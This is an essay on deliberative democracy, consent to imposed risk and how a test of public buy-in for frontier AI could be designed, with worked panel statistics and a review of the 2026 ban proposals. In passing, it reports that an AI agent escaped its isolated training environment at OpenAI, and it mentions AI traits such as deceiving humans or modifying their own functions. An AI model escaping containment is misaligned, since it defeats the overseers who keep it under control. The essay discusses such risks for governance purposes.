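Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls the problem "blind deference". People defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information. She argues that freely agreeing to defer doesn't solve this, because people could also freely hand all their decisions to a dictator.

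"No reason" seems too strong when a panel is nearly unanimous. If 95% of members reach the same conclusion, someone who knows nothing about how her values compare with theirs has good reason to think she would have agreed. Lafont's objection is much stronger against a 60–40 verdict, and most of the nuclear panels' verdicts were that close. People also usually know something about their own values. In South Korea, progressives and conservatives moved in different directions, so a conservative would learn more from how the panel's conservatives voted than from the total. Lafont would say that anyone who checks this is relying on their own judgment rather than deferring to the panel. That seems right, and it is a reason for organisers to publish how each group voted.

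### Replies to the objection

Fishkin denies that people who follow a panel must do so blindly. Organisers can publish the reasons that persuaded its members, and anyone in Japan could consider whether they too would rather not bear the investment risk. He also thinks Lafont does not solve the government's problem, because the government must still choose between an informed majority and an uninformed one. But most people will never read the reasons, and the members themselves may not keep to them, since opinions formed in deliberation often revert.

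Fishkin's longer-term answer is to have everyone deliberate. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed "Deliberation Day", a national holiday on which the government would pay citizens to discuss the issues in small groups. Automated moderators could now run the groups online at much lower cost. Universal deliberation would remove the gap between participants and everyone else that Lafont's objection depends on, but no country has tried it.

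Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argue that citizens need not form their own view of every issue, and that people with little time can sensibly trust a panel's recommendation, much as they follow a party they like. Lafont answers that a party has known values, whereas a representative panel contains people with opposing ones. She also worries that such trust would make opponents look far more isolated than they are. In her example, a proposal that would have won 65% of the vote wins 80% because passive voters copy the panel. About 43% of voters would have to follow the panel without examining the question to produce that result (0.57 × 65% + 43% ≈ 80%). That is a large share, although a smaller one could still decide a close vote.

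Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that people can be represented by someone they did not elect. She says elections favour the rich, the confident and the well connected, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance of power and produces an assembly that looks much more like the population. She wants a large assembly chosen by lot to be the main law-making body. Critics have pointed out that few people accept invitations to such assemblies, and she replies that elected parliaments are far less representative.

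Nwanevu (2026), in *Can We Save Democracy?*, objects that replacing "one person, one vote" with "one person, one lottery ticket" would take power away from almost everyone. If the United States drew a new assembly of 500 every year from its roughly 270 million adults, an American would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of serving during 60 years of adult life. Nwanevu also asks which of two assemblies would represent the public if they reached different conclusions. That is a real possibility, because chance alone can greatly change a panel's judgment.

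Landemore's position is closer to Lafont's than this dispute suggests. In the symposium she writes that the legitimacy of her whole system requires "moments of mass authorization via mass referenda", which citizens should be able to start themselves. She is unsure how often they should happen. A permanent decision about a dangerous technology would be an obvious occasion for such a referendum.

### May a majority impose a chance of death?

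People who lose a vote on a dangerous technology may not get a chance to reverse the decision, whereas they could campaign to repeal a tax. In a country of 10 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. If 40% of the population opposed the technology, 4,000 of those expected deaths would be among its opponents.

Shrader-Frechette (1998) points out in *Risk* that people choose a fatty diet more or less freely but usually have little choice about living with a hazard such as a liquefied gas terminal. Philosophers disagree about what would entitle anyone to impose such a hazard.

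On the strictest view, nobody may expose you to a serious danger unless you agree. This is why surgeons need a patient's permission even when the odds are excellent. This standard is hard to meet for a project that endangers a large population. If one person in 100,000 refuses on average, the chance that everyone in a city of a million agrees is about 1 in 22,000 (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045). Refusals can also conflict. If a reactor would replace a coal plant, one resident may refuse the radiation risk and another the smoke, and the city can't satisfy both. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains that people often escape natural dangers only by accepting technological ones, so doing nothing may also expose someone without their consent.

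In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but allows others to override it only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. In the standard example, drivers endanger one another on the roads, but all of them can travel. On this view, an opponent cannot veto a reactor, but the government owes a benefit to each person the reactor endangers, not just to the public on average.

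Fair exchange is hardest to achieve for people who bear the risk but gain little, like the residents of Ulsan, who lived near the Wolseong plant but had no say in the vote on its waste. Cheaper electricity might compensate them. Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so people would have to receive their share of the benefits beforehand, and those who benefit late or not at all would have a strong complaint.

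A third view bases consent on what people would agree to under fair conditions, such as not knowing who would win or lose. Suppose that a disease will kill 10 people in a population of a million, and that a vaccine would prevent all 10 deaths but kill one other person. If nobody knows who that is, everyone has a reason to agree, because the vaccine cuts their risk by 90%. If a test identified that person in advance, she would refuse, although the number of deaths would be the same. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that societies pay far more to rescue identified people, such as trapped miners, than to save the same number of unidentified ones, and that this is hard to defend. If he is right, we should be either more willing to sacrifice the identified person or less willing to gamble with the unidentified one.

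Theorists also disagree about what people would consent to. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people who did not know their own place in society would choose whatever gave the highest average well-being. The philosopher John Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off. Harsanyi's reasoning could justify accepting a small chance of catastrophe in return for large enough gains, but that trade would be much harder to reconcile with Rawls's reasoning.

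Fishkin's defence of panels resembles this third view, since both appeal to what people would think under better conditions. But a panel can show only what most people would accept. If 40% of its members still refuse after days of evidence and argument, nobody can dismiss their refusal as ignorance, so in that respect deliberation strengthens the minority's complaint.

A majority is not sufficient by itself on any of these views. Hansson's view gives panel members the most to examine: who would bear a risk, who would benefit and what might make the exchange fairer.

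### People outside the vote

The Swedish nuclear plant at Barsebäck stood about 20 km from Copenhagen. Danes could not vote in Sweden's 1980 referendum, although a severe accident could have harmed them. Danish governments spent years pressing for the plant's closure, and its two reactors were the ones Sweden eventually closed for political reasons.

Whether the Danes should have had a vote depends on who a democracy must include. Under the "all affected" principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, so the Danes had a claim. Under the "all subjected" principle, only people who must obey the decision should have a say, and Swedish law did not bind anyone in Copenhagen. Lafont argues that democracy can extend beyond the state without adopting the "all affected" principle. One difficulty with that principle is that almost any large decision affects somebody abroad.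 The Espoo Convention of 1991 is a compromise that requires governments to consult neighbouring countries and their residents about projects likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border, but gives the neighbours no veto.

Consulting only the people nearby is not enough if the danger is worldwide. The 270 million adults in the United States are about 3% of humanity. Even if all of them voted to accept a chance of human extinction, about 97% of the people at risk would have had no say.

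Children have no vote either, and they would live longest with a continuing danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, someone with 10 years left to live faces a total risk of about 1%, and a child with 80 years left faces nearly 8%. In medicine, parents can consent for a child, but doctors and courts can intervene if the choice is against the child's interests. A panel could apply a similar standard by asking whether the technology is a good gamble for a five-year-old. Children can also speak for themselves to some extent, as they did in 2022 when Ireland held an assembly on biodiversity loss with 35 members aged 7 to 17.

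Future generations cannot consent or object, and how much they count often depends on a technical choice. Economists commonly discount future harms, giving them less weight the later they occur. At 3% a year, one death 200 years from now counts for about 1/370 of a death today (1.03²⁰⁰ ≈ 369). Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk assessment*, lists discounting among the methods that can assume an answer about future people's rights without arguing for it. If humanity went extinct, those people would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone would then have been wronged.

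Some organisers have asked participants to represent future generations. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba held discussions in which some groups planned as present-day residents and others imagined living there in 2060. The 2060 groups gave more weight to difficult, long-term projects. Such exercises can draw attention to interests that people would otherwise forget, but the participants are still guessing what their descendants would want.

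### A page for every voter

The Citizens' Initiative Review is meant to combine a panel's depth with a referendum's reach. Weinberg (2026) notes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that one usually comes at the expense of the other. Oregon tried the review in 2010 and made it a permanent part of state elections the following year. Over four or five days, a panel of 20 to 24 voters, chosen to resemble the electorate, questions a ballot measure's supporters and opponents as well as independent experts. The panel then writes one page with the most important facts and the best arguments on each side, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every voter.

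Voters still make the decision, so the procedure does not require them to defer to the panel. Experiments partly show how much the procedure helps them. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled surveys from 13 reviews in five American states between 2010 and 2018, with 10,872 respondents who had not yet voted. The researchers randomly assigned some respondents to read the panel's page, while the others saw either the official voter guide or nothing. Everyone then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true and said how confident they were.

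Among white respondents, the share of confident correct answers was about 10 percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers. The gain was about 7 points among Hispanic respondents, and Black and Asian respondents also gained slightly less than white ones. Education, age, sex and interest in politics made no detectable difference to the gain. Ársælsson and Gastil could not explain the ethnic gap by differences in prior knowledge or faith in deliberation. They suggest that minority voters may doubt that a panel of two dozen people, most of them white in Oregon's case, has heard their concerns.

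The gains are real, but they make the procedure look more effective than it is, because the questions were drawn from the page and the researchers showed it to people who might never have opened the pamphlet. The reviews also dealt mostly with technical issues, and voters might learn less from a page about a morally contentious topic such as editing human embryos.

The page can also change votes. In 2010, 21 of the 24 members of an Oregon panel opposed a measure to impose longer minimum sentences on repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. In an online experiment that John Gastil and other researchers ran before the election, about two-thirds of the people who had not seen the page intended to vote for the measure, compared with roughly 40% of those who had read it. The measure still passed with 57% of the vote. Fewer than half of voters had heard of the review, so the experiment is better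 evidence of how the page affects people who read it than of how it affected the election.

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses sentencing as an example of a subject that politicians should hand over to a commission of experts and ordinary citizens. He fears that one horrific crime could lead angry voters to demand harsh laws that do more harm than good. Lafont replies that informing only the commission leaves everyone else open to manipulation, and that a policy is safe only once the public is convinced. Oregon's experience gives both of them some support. The panel reached a different conclusion from the voters, but it had no lasting effect because too few of them knew about it. A reactor accident could undo a panel's verdict on nuclear power in the same way.

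A small effect can decide a close vote. In 2014 another Oregon panel reviewed a measure to require labels on genetically modified food. Voters rejected the measure by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million, so 419 people switching sides would have reversed the result. Nobody can tell whether the panel's page decided the outcome, but when the margin is that small, whoever picks the panel's witnesses may have more influence than any single campaigner.

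### What each body can authorise

A panel by itself can advise and provide evidence of what people with different values conclude once they know the subject. Lafont values this evidence most when the panel disagrees with the public, because a minority can then use the result to reopen a debate that the majority considers closed. A legislature could also let a panel make limited decisions that are easy to reverse, such as which safeguards a test reactor needs during a one-year licence.

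Other decisions need a legislature. The Cambridge board could recommend rules for DNA research, but only the city council could fine a laboratory for breaking them. Legislatures can also compensate people who bear more than their share of a risk, protect a minority's rights against the majority, and approve treaties with other countries. Voters can remove legislators who decide badly, but they can't hold panel members to account in this way because the members leave once their work is done.

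A general vote gives each adult a chance to say no, which matters most when the decision is permanent. Ireland used all three on abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change in 2018. Voters decided only whether parliament should be free to legislate, not whether to adopt the assembly's detailed proposals, so they endorsed much less than the assembly had recommended.

But the people who lose such a vote have at most gone along with the result, and foreigners, children and future generations have not been asked. If a danger crosses borders, a national vote could authorise a government to negotiate with other countries, but not to accept the risk on their behalf.

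## What a test of public buy-in for frontier AI could require

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 70,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify whose buy-in is required. This matters because no national vote can accept a worldwide danger on behalf of people who had no say.

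### What the clause leaves open

"Public" could mean the citizens of the country where a company builds the system, or everyone the system would endanger. "Strong" could mean a large majority or firmly held views. The South Korean panel's 59.5% vote to finish two reactors would meet a simple-majority requirement but not a two-thirds one. Someone must also decide when the public has bought in, and that decision would need protection from developers, who have an interest in declaring it early, and from campaigners for a ban, who have an interest in it never being declared.

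It is also unclear what kind of acceptance a test should look for. When the Statement came out, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent", which suggests that the absence of protest alone would not be enough. But consent in the strict sense is out of reach, because everyone shares the danger and so everyone would have to agree. At most, a test could realistically find that a large majority endorses the decision and most of the minority will go along with it.

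The order of the two conditions also matters. Many people who tell pollsters they oppose superhuman AI want proof of safety first, so polls today are a poor guide to what the public would think after a scientific consensus. Until then, people can only say what they would accept if certain things turned out to be true.

### Who gives permission in the 2026 proposals

Several more detailed proposals appeared in 2026. In each case, the sponsors say that someone would give or refuse permission, but they describe no procedure for asking the public directly.

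Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A board of AI experts would advise the department.

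*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, mentions no public vote and no way to lift the ban. A later Congress could repeal the ban like any other law, so legislators would decide whether to allow superintelligence. Sanders said that people in America and throughout the world must determine humanity's future, but only Americans elect Congress. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress when Cappelletti (2026) reported on it in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

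Sanders introduced an earlier bill in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would halt construction of new data centres until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from AI. Congress would judge whether its own law was good enough.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI wrote its *UK ASI Draft Bill* to prohibit superintelligence, restrict its precursors and start negotiations on an international agreement. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law.

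Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quote the buy-in clause and give the fullest design for a prohibition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern a halt that could last decades. They suggest that before the council lifted the halt, researchers might need a record of several years of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and governments might need strong controls on misuse. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Public consent is not among the listed conditions, so the two governments could end the prohibition without it.

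OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 comes closest to the Statement's second condition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). But they do not say how society would decide, where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

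OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means predicting the next word is on average as hard as guessing among eight equally likely words. Experts may find perplexity useful for comparing models, but a citizen can't sensibly support or oppose a perplexity of 8. OpenAI also says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and a panel could discuss that.

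The proposals also differ on what counts as superintelligence. The Statement is about AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A voter could want to ban the first kind but welcome the second. The Act would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A critic argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. If so, people who tell pollsters they support banning superintelligence may be endorsing a law that covers products they use every day.

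### Five ways to ask

A government that wanted to apply the buy-in clause could choose among several tests.

| Test | What a pass would show | How it could pass wrongly | How it could fail wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Most people say yes without preparation | The wording is friendly, or people imagine a better chatbot | People dislike the word "superintelligence" but would accept the actual plan |
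| Legislative vote | Politicians who face re-election accept responsibility | Lobbying or party discipline decides the vote | A minority of legislators blocks what most voters want |
| Referendum | Most of those who voted said yes | A campaign misled voters, or most of the danger falls abroad | People voted against the government, or stayed at home to defeat a turnout rule |
| Deliberative panel | A cross-section of the public accepts the plan after studying it | The witnesses were one-sided, or technology enthusiasts volunteered | The lottery picked unusual members, or the last speaker frightened them |
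| Combination | Informed and general opinion agree | Every stage relied on the same mistaken briefing | Each extra stage adds another chance of failing by accident |

Polls are cheap enough to repeat every month, so a government can use them to notice when opinion is changing. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters in an October survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But support for the same ban can differ threefold depending on which alternative the poll offers, so a company or a campaign could probably get a pass or a fail on a poll-based test of public buy-in by choosing the question.

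Of these, only a law can directly fine a developer or close a laboratory. It is weaker evidence of what the public thinks, because people elect legislators for many reasons. A legislature's rules can also let a minority block a majority. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block most bills, and in theory they could come from states with little more than a tenth of the population.

Referendums and panels have nearly opposite faults, which is the main reason to combine them, as Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review does for ballot measures.

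### A combined test, for illustration

The test below is an illustration. No government has adopted it, and other pass marks could be reasonable. It applies only to permission to train AI systems beyond an agreed limit.

Permission has to come before training, because waiting until a company wants to release a system could be too late. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped the isolated environment where the company was training it. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

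Panel members should answer a conditional question. Organisers describe the kind of system, its expected benefits and its safeguards. They then list several probabilities of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and each member marks those at which the law should permit the system. Members can also answer "none of these". Outside assessors estimate the real risk, but members choose what the government should do when assessors disagree.

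Each kind of stability then has its own requirement.

| Kind of stability | What the organisers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance to wording | Half of the small groups read each risk as a percentage, and half as "1 in X" | Support differs by no more than 10 points |
| Agreement between panels | Two panels with different members, moderators and witnesses answer the same question | Both reach 60%, no more than 10 points apart |
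| Robustness to argument | Supporters and opponents each write half of the briefing, and critics then get six months to look for flaws | Both panels are still at 60% after hearing the critics |
| Persistence | Members answer again when they return after six months, before hearing anything new | Support has fallen by no more than 10 points |
| Durability of the decision | Voters or parliament turn the standard into law, with the grounds for reopening it written in | A majority of votes cast |

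Organisers should draw both panels from a sample stratified by attitude to AI, as South Korea's organisers stratified theirs by view of the reactors. Each panel also needs its own witnesses, because two panels that hear the same persuasive engineer provide much less evidence than two that hear different ones.

### The test with numbers

Suppose a country convenes two panels of 400 people, each divided into 40 groups of ten. At the end of the first round, the shares of members willing to permit the system are:

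| Stated chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths worldwide | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 million | 24% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | 47% | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 66% | 62% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | 73% | 71% |

In both panels, at least 60% of members accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 1,000, so 1 in 10,000 becomes the proposed standard. By the rule in the first section, someone who accepts the smaller risk and refuses the larger one thinks the catastrophe would be between about 1,000 and 10,000 times as bad as the technology is good. More than a quarter of members refuse even at 1 in 100,000. The organisers should ask them why, because some will object to any such gamble and others may not have understood the numbers.

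The panels differ by 4 points at the proposed standard, and chance could easily account for that. With the clustering assumed earlier for the reactor panel, 400 people in groups of ten give about as much precision as 211 independent respondents. If 60% of the population would support the standard after deliberating, the gap that chance alone can open between the panels, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 211) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 points.

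The 10-point limit is just above this, so two panels that differ only by chance would exceed it about 4% of the time. If different witnesses had really moved the panels 20 points apart, the measured gap would stay within the limit only about 2% of the time. Two panels of 40 would be too small for this test, because chance alone can produce a gap of 21 points between them.

Requiring 60% support from both panels also makes a pass by chance less likely. If true support were 55%, a single panel would reach 60% about 7% of the time, and both would reach it about 0.5% of the time. However, the requirement also makes wrongful failures more likely. If true support were 65%, a single panel would fall short about 6% of the time, and at least one of the two would fall short about 12% of the time.

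Suppose support for accepting a risk of 1 in 10,000 is 67% in the groups that read percentages and 61% in those that read "1 in X". Each half contains 400 people, so this 6-point gap, too, could be due to chance. If the gap had been 15 points, the organisers could have said only that the public accepts the risk when it is written as 0.01%, not when it is written as 1 in 10,000.

The members return six months later. On arrival, 58% support the standard, down from 64%. They reread the briefing, and critics present their best objections. At the end, support is 63% in Panel A and 61% in Panel B, so the standard passes. Because support recovered after the rereading, forgetting probably explains more of the earlier fall than second thoughts do. Suppose too that 19% of members have changed sides since the first round. That is more than twice the 8% or so that noise alone might produce, and the organisers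 should publish that figure next to the nearly unchanged total.

The country then holds a referendum on the standard, and 57% vote for it. The law sets no minimum turnout, because Taiwan's minimum let opponents of a reactor win by not voting.

Now a company applies to train a system. Five independent teams of assessors put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 40,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 12,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. The system just meets the standard if the panels chose to rely on the middle estimate. Suppose they chose the highest instead, which is fifty times the standard's limit, so the government refuses the application. In this example there is public buy-in for the standard but not for the system, and neither a poll nor a yes-or-no referendum would have revealed the difference.

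The company could add safeguards and apply again, but the standard would be hard to meet. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the company's case for safety contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe if it does, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit however good the rest of the case is. A panel needs to hear this before it votes, because otherwise its members may not realize that the condition they are setting is in practice a ban.

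The law should also state when the standard itself comes up for review:

- Someone shows that the organisers or a witness hid important evidence from the panels.
- An incident occurs that most of the assessors had considered very unlikely.
- New evidence changes the expected benefits by a large factor.
- Five years have passed.

A bad poll or a change of government would not trigger a review, although a new parliament could still repeal the law. During a review, developers should not start new training under the old permission. Otherwise, they could finish an irreversible step before the public had reconsidered it.

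### What an assembly should leave to others

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it, and to reviewing, after the event, whether institutions acted legitimately. They should not diagnose a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve dangerous information. In an emergency, officials should choose the response within bounds that an assembly helped to set beforehand.

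The illustrative test mostly follows the same division. Its panels set the acceptable level of risk, and assessors decide whether a system meets it. The emergency bounds would be a useful addition. For example, a panel could decide that officials may order a company to shut down a model for up to 30 days on suspicion alone but need a court's approval to keep it off longer.

This division does not fully separate values from facts. Choosing to ask about deaths, rather than unemployment or a loss of human control that kills nobody, is itself a value judgment, so the panels should have some say in which harms the question covers. A short preliminary jury could pick them, much as South Australia's first jury picked the issues for its second.

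A panel that reviews a company's gamble after learning the outcome may praise a reckless company that was lucky, because people tend to judge decisions by their results. Nobody could review a decision that caused human extinction. Reviews of near misses, such as the escape at OpenAI, are probably the most valuable, especially if the panel first reads only what the company knew at the time.

### Speed and secrecy

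An obvious objection is that AI companies move faster than any assembly. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The gap between the two rounds of the illustrative test is 13 times as long as that wait.

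The panels set a standard once and assessors apply it many times, so that comparison would be damaging only if each new model needed its own panels. Companies also partly choose the pace of development. Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and OpenAI accepted what it called "a real competitive cost" when it paused. Companies that delay voluntarily could wait six months for a public decision about a permanent risk if their competitors had to wait too.

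Rapid progress also makes standards go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. On that trend, a training run of 10²⁵ operations two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁵ today. If a panel approved a limit on computation, developers could soon build systems well beyond what its members had in mind without exceeding the limit. A limit on what a system can do, such as carrying out AI research without human help, would stay relevant longer, but compliance is harder to measure, and a developer may learn only after training that a system has passed the limit.

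Panels can set an acceptable risk without learning dangerous details, such as how a model might help someone design a pathogen, just as jurors considering a reactor don't need the plans of its security system. The assessors do need those details, so panels have to trust people who have seen evidence that they can't see. Distrust was one of the main reasons South Australia's jurors refused nuclear waste. Letting critics choose some of the assessors would help, because a sceptical panel member would have some reason to believe an assessor they chose who had read the secret material and said it wouldn't change the estimate.

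### Capture and persuasion

Companies and campaigners both have an interest in the outcome and already pay for research on public opinion. Casar objects to letting companies rely on "their own risk tolerance", which he says no other industry is allowed to do. A government could fund the panels itself, fix the agenda by law and let each side choose half of the witnesses. This won't satisfy everyone. In South Korea, both sides wrote part of the briefing and still called the process unfair.

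The assessors may be the more attractive target, because once the standard is law, their estimates decide each application. How many of the five a company or a campaign would need to win over depends on the rule for disagreements:

| Estimate that counts | Assessors a company needs for approval | Assessors opponents need for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 5 | 1 |
| Second highest | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 |

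Using the highest estimate protects well against a company, but it lets one stubborn or dishonest pessimist block everything. The second-highest estimate may be a sensible compromise for a permanent risk. In the worked case, the second-highest estimate is 1 in 2,000, so the government would still refuse.

AI itself could also influence the result. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman describes how political groups use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. Signatures are weaker evidence of public concern when they cost almost nothing to collect, which is one reason the illustrative law doesn't let a petition reopen the standard. In a vote on more powerful AI, many voters will also ask an existing AI system to explain the question, and the company that built that system may have a lot of money at stake.

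Panels that meet in person, with human moderators and witnesses, are easier to protect from outside persuasion than an electorate of millions, but members can still be influenced when they go home between sessions. Organisers could ask one of the two panels to stay at the venue without AI tools and let the other live normally. If the two gave very different answers, outside persuasion would be one plausible cause. It would also be a plausible cause of a large gap between the panels' answers and the referendum result, although the voters might just be less informed.

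### A bias towards refusal

A test with many requirements favours existing law. If the public supports a standard, and that standard has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of five requirements, it will meet all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Supporters of AI can fairly complain that nobody put the prohibition itself through such a test.

A wrongful refusal may be easier to correct than a wrongful permission, because the government can run the test again next year, but people the system would have saved die in the meantime. Suppose the system would save a million lives a year. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay saves more lives in expectation than it loses if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than 1 in 8,000 (1 million / 8 billion). By this measure, someone who thinks another year of safety research would cut that chance from 3% to 2.9%, a reduction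 of 1 in 1,000, should wait, while someone who puts the whole risk at 1 in 30 million should not, because even eliminating it would save fewer lives than the delay would lose.

So caution has drawbacks too, and its advocates can't assume that the default should be no. One fairer arrangement would apply the same test to the ban. If neither permission nor prohibition reached 60% in both panels, the government could allow only reversible steps, such as specialised medical systems or small trials in an isolated laboratory. This would still favour caution, but it would keep producing evidence.

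### Countries that hold no test

A country that tests public buy-in may fall behind one that doesn't. President Trump made this argument bluntly in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", as Roll Call reported. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, partly agree. They think the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause, the same length of time as between the panels' two rounds.

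A rival changes the question a panel should answer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% if one country builds superintelligence and 2% if two do. If the rival will build it anyway, refusing lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, not to zero. The panel should weigh that extra percentage point against the dangers it sees in its country being the weaker one.

But if both countries reason this way, they can end up with a risk that neither accepted. Suppose each country's panels would permit an added risk of up to 1.5%. Each panel sees its own country's project adding 1 percentage point and approves it, and everyone then faces 2%. Even if both national tests were run perfectly, they would give the wrong result, because each panel treated the other country's decision as fixed. A panel could avoid this by answering twice, once assuming the rival goes ahead and once assuming it will stop if their own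 country does. A large majority for stopping together would give the government a mandate to negotiate, which most of the 2026 proposals lack.

An agreement could even require each member country to hold a test, and Scher and colleagues' executive council could make the results a condition for lifting the halt. Other countries probably couldn't rely on the result from a country where people can't safely criticise the government. In China, the township of Zeguo used a deliberative poll in 2005 to choose which roads and other public works to build, and local officials followed the participants' advice. But opposing a national AI programme could carry far more political risk than choosing roads. Foreign observers could check how organisers drew the sample and whether critics spoke, but not whether participants felt free to answer honestly.
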